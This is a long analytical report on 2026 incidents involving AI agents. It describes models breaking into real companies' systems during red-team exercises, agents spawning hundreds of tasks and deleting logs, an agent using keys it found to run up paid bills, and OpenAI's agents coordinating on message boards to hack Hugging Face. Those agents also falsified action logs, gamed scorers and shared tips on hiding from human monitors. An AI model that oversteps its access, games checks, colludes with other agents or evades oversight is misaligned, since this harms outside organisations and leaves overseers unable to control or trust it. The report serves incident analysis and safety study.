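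Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the access.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The model recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. Across the four runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In at least one, it also deleted a user's account.

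In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's database.

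The remaining run involved an unreleased research model. The machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model went looking for it and reached the internet. It tested whether what it had found was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped after recognising the company's name.

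The July search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because the task was now impossible. The abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to abort seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for the target and broke into a third party's system. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

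The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, may be low mainly because few of those runs put a model in the same position. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

### Dependency failure, loss of control or security failure?

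The incidents count as dependency failures because Anthropic relied on a partner's environment that was not what Anthropic thought it was. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Two of the four began when the target became unavailable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) observes that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline, and asks partners to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved.

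An agent also needs a way to quit. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The broken dependency and the lack of a way to quit together did much to cause the original incident.

They don't explain everything, though. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. By September it had revised that view. When it gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately, they classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run itself, only about 1% of the model's steps clearly acknowledged this.

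Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model said that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that it had reached a live system. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The false instruction probably made its behaviour worse, but a model that took harm to outsiders more seriously would have stopped much sooner.

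These were also clear losses of control. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to step in, which nobody at PocketOS had. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stepped in. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on such incidents, compares logs that nobody queries to "archaeology". One run ended when the session timed out, another when the model used up its token budget, and the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely ended when the victim's system stopped responding. Anthropic also could not undo the harm, because the models had already read other people's data.

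For the victims, the incident was a security failure because they had weaknesses an outsider could exploit. It made little difference to them whether that outsider was a criminal or a misdirected test. The firm whose scanner leaked its credentials also suffered a dependency failure, because it had installed a compromised package. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the scanner was doing its normal job and that the model had no prior information that the firm existed.

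Each label therefore implies a different fix. If this was a dependency failure, Anthropic should verify what its partners set up. If it was a loss of control, Anthropic should watch long runs and provide a working way to stop them. If it was a security failure, the victims should repair their own systems. "Loss of control" is the best single description of what went wrong at Anthropic, because live monitoring could have limited the harm even with internet access left on and the models behaving just as badly.

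Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published much that reflects poorly on it but also chose what to test. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). By September, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had agreed to investigate, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

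### Many agents on one model

A fault in a model can affect every agent that runs on it. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that is unavailable 1% of the time. If each company uses a different provider and the outages are unrelated, about ten agents are down at any moment, and the other 990 companies can cover for them. If they all use the same provider, the average is still ten, but all 1,000 agents are down together 1% of the time and none are down otherwise.

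A flaw in a model's behaviour can spread as widely as an outage, but without anyone noticing. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. Anyone who builds an agent on Mythos 5 inherits the results of that choice and has no practical way to inspect it.

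The four Opus 4.7 runs are a small observed case of shared failure. They ran separately, yet all four mistook the same real company for their target, and none stopped when it recognised that the company was real. They shared an environment and a misleading name as well as a model. The incidents are far from the large-scale version of this risk, in which one flaw makes thousands of customers' agents do damage at the same time. Each run involved a single agent, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

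Using several providers protects well against outages but may do less against weaknesses that their models share. Kaynar and colleagues tested four models from three developers, and in all four, missing data produced more false answers than any other fault. If a company's main agent adds up only half of March's payments and reports the result as the total, a second agent on a rival's model could easily make the same mistake. A payment count taken directly from the bank would be a better check.

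## How one kind of failure leads to another

When a tool breaks, the damage often appears elsewhere. If a company's ledger agent keeps retrying a broken formatting tool, the company might first learn of the fault from a cloud bill for thousands of paid retries. One failure leads to another only if the second would not have happened without the first. Two failures can occur in the same incident without one leading to the other, because a single careless decision can cause them separately. For example, a password that grants broad access, left in a shared folder, can let a thief in and also let an agent overspend the next day.

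For trouble to spread in this way, something also has to let it through, such as a missing limit or an unnecessary permission.

### From a failed tool to a large bill

The best real example involves another ledger agent. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security investigators, describes the case, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail. A global financial services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts, with direct permission to read and change the company's billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field with nothing usable in it, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions,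 although nobody had attacked it.

The loop works out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. An agent that waited for a model's reply each time could not go that fast, so this one probably had many attempts running at once. An ordinary step costs a few cents, so either each call sent the model a very long context, or some calls went to an expensive service other than the model.

The agent spent about $830 a minute, more than 180 times the average rate of the DN42 agent. If somebody had received an alert and shut the agent down within 15 minutes, the company would still have lost about $12,500. At the same rate, a hard cap of $500 would have stopped it in 36 seconds.

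A cap would have done less to protect the disrupted transactions, since an agent can do a lot of damage to live data in 36 seconds. They were disrupted because the agent had permission to change the databases. Churchill points out that an agent which could only propose corrections could not have touched live data, however long it looped. The same broken tool therefore led to a large bill because there was no cap, and to a loss of control because of the agent's permissions.

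Churchill also argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem, because there was no adversary. That is true of tests that look for intruders, but a test that breaks the tool on purpose, as Kaynar and colleagues did in their experiments, might well have caught it.

The case is decent evidence that a failed tool can cause a runaway bill, although the company is unnamed and outsiders can't verify what happened. It doesn't show how often this happens. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents that received missing or garbled data usually repeated the faulty call at most once, so loops of thousands of calls are probably rare.

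### From a hostile tool to a large bill

An attacker who controls what a tool returns can run up a company's bill, a form of denial of wallet, because the company pays for the model to process the tool's results again at every later step.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, ran 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme session, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens in total as in its first call. This number is less impressive than it looks, because the total grows to a large multiple of the first call in any long run. Without any attack, the ledger agent starts with 10,000 tokens and reads 41.8 million over 200 steps, a multiple of 4,180.

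At list prices, 69 attacked sessions cost an average of 82 cents each, and the most expensive cost $3.40. Nine normal sessions averaged 1.4 cents, with a maximum of 2.5 cents. The attacked sessions cost almost 60 times as much on average, but the normal sessions involved a different task, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

When Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and normal sessions that both lasted four turns, the attacked ones cost between 12% less and 31% more. Most of the added cost in the longer sessions therefore seems to have come from extra turns rather than more expensive ones. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the cost multiple also rose with the number of turns (a correlation of 0.79).

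In a small test with GPT-5.5, unnecessary text in tool results accumulated from one model call to the next. Eight sessions ran the same three-page document search, and in some of them the tool's results contained about 400 unnecessary tokens each. When every result had the extra text, the model's second call was 404 tokens longer than normal, its third 812 and its fourth 1,214. All eight sessions found the right answer, so a user who checked only the answer would not have noticed the extra tokens.

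In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a better baseline by running the same models, questions and tools without the attack. They used a simulator and counted the tokens that six models wrote while answering 464 questions. The largest increase was 658-fold, from an average of 87 tokens per question to 57,255, and the smallest was 66-fold. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens written, the largest increase raises the cost of a question from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. The agents still answered most questions correctly.

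Both studies thus suggest a typical loss of under a dollar per session. It would take about 61,000 of Zhang and colleagues' average attacked sessions to match the $50,000 ledger bill. A loss of under a dollar is a minor nuisance to someone with one agent, but a company whose agents ran 10,000 of these attacked sessions a day would lose about $8,200 a day. Losses per session could also be larger now, since most of the models in both studies are older or smaller than the ones companies use for long tasks.

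Zhou and colleagues also found that the attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines. An attack that runs up one customer's bill can therefore cause a dependency failure for other customers on the same hardware.

### How well the defences worked

Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious and had separate safety models read the whole record of each run. Each method caught fewer than 3% of the attacks. The safety models look for harmful content, and these runs contained none. The agents were doing what the user had asked, but at far greater length than necessary.

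Hard caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the cap allowed. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe caps as throttles that do not detect or prevent the abuse. That is fair, but a cap still serves its purpose if it keeps the loss within the limit the deployer set.

Zhang and colleagues' defence limits the size of the context, how fast it grows, how many rounds of tool calls the agent makes, and how much the session costs. The harness checks these limits before each new call to the model. The checks stopped all 41 attacks replayed from recordings, under each of three settings. A recorded attack can't adapt, so a live attacker might do better. In a separate live trial, the defence blocked all ten sessions that resembled attacks and let all 20 normal tasks finish.

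Those normal tasks had only four steps each, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits can interrupt longer legitimate work.

They also audited 95 public code repositories for MCP servers and connections. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one limited cost. They argue that these limits belong in the customer's harness, which makes their absence from the repositories less worrying. A tool under an attacker's control would be unlikely to enforce a spending limit anyway.

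### Stolen credentials

An attacker earns nothing directly by wasting a stranger's money, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone tries it. Stealing access to a model pays much better. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* reports that thieves resell stolen access for 40–60% less than the retail price, and that the average price of an account doubled in 2026. If a thief's customers use a victim's account for $100,000 worth of model access at retail prices in a day, the thief can collect $40,000 to $60,000 and pays nothing for the computing.

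Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some of the incidents they investigated. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Techzine gives the same daily figure from another security firm, Sysdig, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts the worst case at $1 million.

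These worst cases come from companies that sell security, but individual victims have lost money just as fast. Rod Danan, who runs the interview-preparation company Prentus, said attackers with a stolen key ran up $10,138 in charges in about half an hour. At that rate, the charges would have passed $100,000 in five hours.

*Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026) places Danan's case in a series that began with a change at Google. Developers had put Google Maps keys on public web pages, as Google had instructed. Google later extended what such keys could do, without clearly saying so, and they began to work for its Gemini models as well, though many of the developers had never used Gemini. This change in a dependency turned harmless public keys into a security vulnerability, which then led to the bills.

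Intruders with stolen AI access can also use it for the break-in itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers can run their operation on the victim's own AI services, where it blends in with normal traffic and the victim pays for it. A company that ignores a strange AI bill may therefore be overlooking an intruder.

A breach can also spread when attackers use it to tamper with software that other people rely on. Mandiant investigated an intrusion at a software company where an AI coding assistant recommended a package that attackers had tampered with. After the package was installed, the attackers stole credentials and spread malicious code to about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. They then tampered with a package that the company published, and another employee installed it.

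An attacker can sometimes turn a security vulnerability into a loss of control just by talking to the agent. Pogorelec describes a Mandiant test in which the testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an account outside the company. Nothing blocked the transfer because the account was on a website the company had approved. The test is strong evidence that this is possible because the testers did it on a real system, but it doesn't show how often real attackers succeed.

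### From lost control to a large bill

An agent that goes beyond its task usually spends money on the extra work. The most expensive example began on 10 July 2026, when a Codex user asked for a check of one module's user interface. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) retells the user's account, which became public on 26 September. The agent reportedly started 826 child tasks without asking, switched from GPT-5.5 to a more capable model, and went on to work on the product's servers, login system and release. The user had set no spending limit or alert, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

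That comes to about $94 per child task, so a limit of $100 on each one might have let most of the spending through.

The evidence is much weaker than for the $50,000 ledger case, because it consists of one user's account and an estimate. Cross describes the $78,000 both as charges and as the value of the tokens used, so it isn't clear how much the user actually paid. The counters recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 tasks. Even if all $78,000 had gone on that group, the price would have been 53 cents per million tokens. That looks low for a leading model, unless nearly all of the text was cached or the counters recorded the same tokens more than once.

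Most of the logs are missing and, according to the account, the agent deleted them. Without them, no one can retrace the agent's decisions, and it is hard to confirm who or what removed the logs. The OpenAI statements that Cross quotes concern other incidents from that summer. A very high total can also be the result of a billing fault. OpenAI had trouble with its own metering in 2026, when it reset Codex users' limits three times after abnormal consumption in June and promised refunds after an investigation into overbilling that began in September.

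The DN42 case is better evidence that loss of control leads to cost, because members of the network watched the agent working and AWS issued a bill. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, the operator asked the community for donations to pay the bill.

### From rising bills to weaker oversight

Spending might also weaken control, because oversight costs money. The accountant spends 50 minutes a day reviewing the ledger agent's 200 requests. If the company pays $60 an hour for that time, the review costs $50 a day. If the agent's tokens also cost $50 a day, a manager who wants to save money could start with either. If tokens then become ten times cheaper, the review makes up 91% of the total and is the obvious thing to cut. Cheaper agents may thus increase the pressure to stop checking them. A company with a rapidly rising token bill might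 also cut the review, to pay for the tokens.

This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and the cases above don't illustrate it. In the reported accounts of the ledger agent, the 826 tasks and DN42, the limits were missing from the start, and nobody removed a check to save money.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates a related trade-off between reducing the cost of an agent's context and preserving a record of what the agent has done. On one set of tasks, keeping every earlier tool result in full was 21–36% more expensive than deleting or summarising the old ones. On tasks that required earlier information, agents that deleted old results succeeded only twice in twelve attempts with each of two providers. Agents that kept a summary succeeded ten times with one provider and eleven with the other. The experiment supports the argument only indirectly, because it left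 the agents' instructions in place and measured success rather than safety.

Pressure on spending can also strengthen control. A hard spending cap stops an agent whatever it is doing, and a company that reads its bills closely will find a runaway agent sooner. The effect depends largely on whether the company saves money by restricting its agents or by cutting the number of people who check them.

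### One session and a $453 bill

In July 2026, several of these failures occurred together in a single Codex session. The developer who paid for it, dev112, had divided a large image and video analysis job between ten sessions on a ChatGPT subscription, each with instructions to keep working until its share was complete (*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, 2026). One session used up its subscription allowance, which would not renew until 25 July. By dev112's account, the agent then wrote programs that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from a settings file in its working folder. The programs also used a key for Google's Gemini from the same file.

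On 19 July, the programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The programs also incurred Gemini charges, but dev112 couldn't separate them from the normal use of the same key. OpenAI automatically charged dev112's card three times, for $329.25 in total. The bill for the month reached $812.47, although dev112 had set a spending limit of $600.

None of the paid calls appeared in Codex's log, because separate programs had made them. The developer, dev112, discovered them on the billing page. Request logging on the OpenAI account had been off, so dev112 had no example request numbers when OpenAI's support team asked for them. Support confirmed that OpenAI bills such calls as ordinary pay-per-use traffic, and later closed the case without compensation.

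The cost is credible because dev112 has a usage export and invoices for it. It comes to about $7.30 per million tokens, roughly fourteen times the price implied by the $78,000 estimate, which is another reason to be careful with that estimate.

The order of events is less certain. The developer says that the agent wrote the programs after its allowance ran out, but the transcript lines the developer cites suggest the reverse. The agent's work on the programs appears in the first quarter of the transcript, while the message about the allowance appears in the last few lines. A session that has lost access to its model also can't write new programs. Perhaps the agent chose the paid route earlier and the programs kept running after the session stopped, in which case the missing allowance didn't cause the spending.

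| Link | What happened | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency to cost | By dev112's account, the subscription became unavailable and the agent switched to a paid service | A harness that ends the run, including any programs the agent has started, when the allowance runs out |
| Security to cost | The agent's folder contained working keys to two paid services | A working folder without keys |
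| Control to cost | Programs that dev112 didn't know about made 1,917 paid requests | A hard cap on each key |
| Cost to control | Automatic payments kept the programs running without anyone having to approve more money | No automatic payments |

The last of these differs from the argument about expensive reviewers because dev112 wasn't trying to save money. But each automatic payment removed an occasion when someone would have had to look at the account. Turning off automatic payments would probably have cut the OpenAI loss by half or more.

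The developer, dev112, now tells agents to use no paid services and to stop when they reach a limit. The original instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention the pay-per-use service. After years of using Claude Code, which had always asked before spending money, dev112 expected Codex to do the same. The new instruction is sensible, but it works only if the agent follows it. Another forum member suggested that Codex should ask for a fixed budget before moving from a subscription to paid use. dev112 pointed out that a question inside Codex would not stop a separate program that can read the key.

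Removing the keys from the folder is the best single change, because it works no matter why or when the agent tries to use them. Without the keys, the programs would have had no way to pay, and the job would have waited until 25 July. But the application reads its keys from a file in that folder, so dev112 would have had to give the agents a separate one.

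## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In the Codex session, all four risks occurred together during one developer's day of work. They occurred together on a far larger scale inside OpenAI between May and July 2026, when hundreds of the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were not part of any product. OpenAI was training and testing them internally with fewer safeguards than its customers' agents have, partly to measure how well its models could hack without restrictions.

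The behaviour in these runs is therefore a poor guide to how the agents that companies use will behave. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during the same kind of test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. The experiments were preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but it is easy to believe that the rate would be lower under those conditions.

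However, some of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI offers to the public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 5% of the agents ran on this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an unreleased research model of similar size. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

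### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, and many to work without internet access. They could install software from an OpenAI-run package server, all using the same credential. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It kept trying for a long time and accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, some agents had bypassed their isolation and reached the internet.

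OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that people at the company noticed some of this activity on four occasions:

| Date | What somebody saw | What happened next | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the notes, and internet access that the tests did not allow | The activity continued | About six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Two weeks before |
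| 5 July | The package server had gone down late on 4 July under the agents' activity, and they had administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July | Six days before |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and, a day later, made the connection to Hugging Face | Eight days after it began |

The decision on 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but it was easier to make at the time because the staff were watching a test in which the agents were supposed to hack. Responders can learn very little from a hacking alert during such a test unless they know exactly which systems the agents are allowed to attack.

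OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. But the staff who answered the June alert had identified the board, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The people deciding whether to resume the tests needed this information and did not have it. Replacing the server happened to wipe the agents' notes, but by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, the agents had built a new board.

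OpenAI's staff saw the agents misbehaving two weeks before the worst of the harm and could have stopped them, unlike in the loss of control at PocketOS, where nobody could have acted within nine seconds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company failed to act on several warnings. The outage was also a dependency failure, because the agents broke a server that they themselves relied on.

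### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI restarted on 7 July, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that had used the new message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged.

The first post on the board was a plea for help from an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, which had concluded that its task was impossible. Ten hours later, another agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 shared its notes with the second agent, which then gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to ruin their own chances on the test to find out something useful for the others.

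On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used such credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also took more credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents joined the attack.

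Many of the agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. The exchange resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading text came from a fellow agent rather than an outsider. A few agents refused and left the board, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

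The attack seems to have mostly ended by luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not expected to run out of budget. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose agents they were. It announced the attack on 16 July.

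OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its data was safe. By then OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's internal network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI stopped the tests only after an alert about activity inside its own systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face might have discovered it anyway, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

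This was a security failure for Hugging Face, as it was for the victims of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI also had security failures, such as the single credential that many agents shared.

### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

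Some of the 198 may just have been very hard. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or around 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If both figures are right, models had found correct answers to dozens of these tasks, presumably by unintended routes.

These agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and some had budgets that let them run for days. They could have done little harm if they had stopped after an hour. OpenAI had allowed them far more reasoning than its products do, to find the limit of what the models could achieve. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to find the board and join in. The agents also had no accepted way to report a broken task and stop, a gap that also contributed to Anthropic's incidents.

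Most of the agents' effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a shortcut that gave them the answer to any task. They held back from submitting the answers because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its answer on the first evening and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to pass this nonexistent check by deception, and broke into another company to learn more about it.

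That is the closest the agents themselves came to cost escalation. It is an imperfect example because OpenAI chose the large budgets and the agents may have stayed within them. The budget figures were removed from the published messages, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate what the computing cost.

Training had made some of this behaviour more likely. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. The training system rewarded this as a success. OpenAI later found that such tampering had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. Agents' sharing of data with each other through unofficial channels also rose sharply, probably because OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official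 one.

OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, but it was not running during these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had already improved the system with the incident in mind. It is still plausible, since the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning.

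Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the log show a different action from the one it ran. All were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. An operator who relied only on the action log would have had a partly false account of what the agents did.

### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI has changed its explanation since July. It first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The technical report calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents.

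Wijk and colleagues agree about those ingredients but differ on the motive. OpenAI's main explanation is that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents wanted above all to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI's own account also describes this preoccupation with scoring, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. It still affects the remedy. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little to stop agents that already had them, whereas telling the agents truthfully how the test worked might have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face. (They would still have cheated on the test.)

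The outside review is the best evidence about what the agents did and why, because the reviewers could read over a thousand transcripts with the models' full reasoning. However, Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The review's formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all of the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the way it investigated. So nobody independent has publicly assessed the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, even though that date falls within the formal period.

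The size of the task also limited the investigation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing and could remove anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is marked with a note.

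ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details of the hack for others in the industry to study and providing $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

The review's scope was too narrow to show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Evidence on that question came from other sources within weeks.

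### A German wiki and a question about skin medicines

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that hardly anyone was using. Fortune (2026), citing a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective, reports that OpenAI's agents turned it into a private message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, including tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

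OpenAI calls this kind of activity "agent spam". Anyone can edit a wiki, so it requires no break-in, and the harm falls on whoever has to clean up. Checking 15,000 edits at 30 seconds each would take a volunteer moderator 125 hours, or more than three working weeks.

The tips about human monitors seem to conflict with both accounts of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to deceive human reviewers there, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents tampered with records only to fool the automatic scorer. The accounts may all be correct, since they cover different episodes. But the finding that agents weren't trying to hide from people applies to a few days in July, and it would be unwise to extend it to everything OpenAI's agents did that year.

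The Australian cases are more serious because they involved government systems. In June, OpenAI asked agents to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. On 18 June, an agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* lists three other public bodies whose sites the agents accessed: the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, the health department of Victoria and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI says the agents accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

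Looking up public spending on skin medicines is ordinary desk research, very different from a hacking test. OpenAI may be right that the Hugging Face attack, which needed hundreds of cooperating agents, resulted from a rare combination of circumstances. But unauthorised access on a smaller scale seems to have required much less.

OpenAI found the Medicare access in mid-August, while going through old records, and told Services Australia on 10 September, nearly four weeks later and 84 days after the access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, signed "Best". OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before notifying the agency, and now says it should have shared its early findings.

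The recipients were also slow to respond. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the national cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that show further delays and worries in Canberra. Even when a company detects its agents' mistakes, the victim can remain exposed if the warning goes to an inbox that somebody checks once a day.

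In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the breach and its response to it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October.

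OpenAI gave the next notice faster. On 29 September, it discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government site and non-public historical bushfire data in June. It reviewed the case for 48 hours before telling the authorities, and disclosed it on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) counts this as the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice.

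### The search through 50 petabytes

OpenAI found these cases by searching month by month through about 50 petabytes of training and testing records. It estimates that a person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text, so AI models do most of the reading. They narrow the material in three rounds, and human investigators examine what is left. Zahn reports that the work uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs over half a million dollars a day.

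That works out at about $3 per processor per hour, which is consistent with an earlier estimate. In early August, OpenAI said that it had used 3 million processor-hours on the investigation. At $3 each, those would cost $9 million, which is within the range of $4 million to $15 million given by experts consulted by Fortune (2026). A month of the later search costs at least $15 million.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has got around an organisation's security controls without permission or interfered with its service, and says it errs on the side of sending one when the facts are unclear. A notice does not by itself mean that private information was exposed or a system was compromised. Some of the sites belonged to governments and universities, partly because agents doing research look for authoritative sources. A month into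 its search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the break-in at Hugging Face, though it expected to send more notices.

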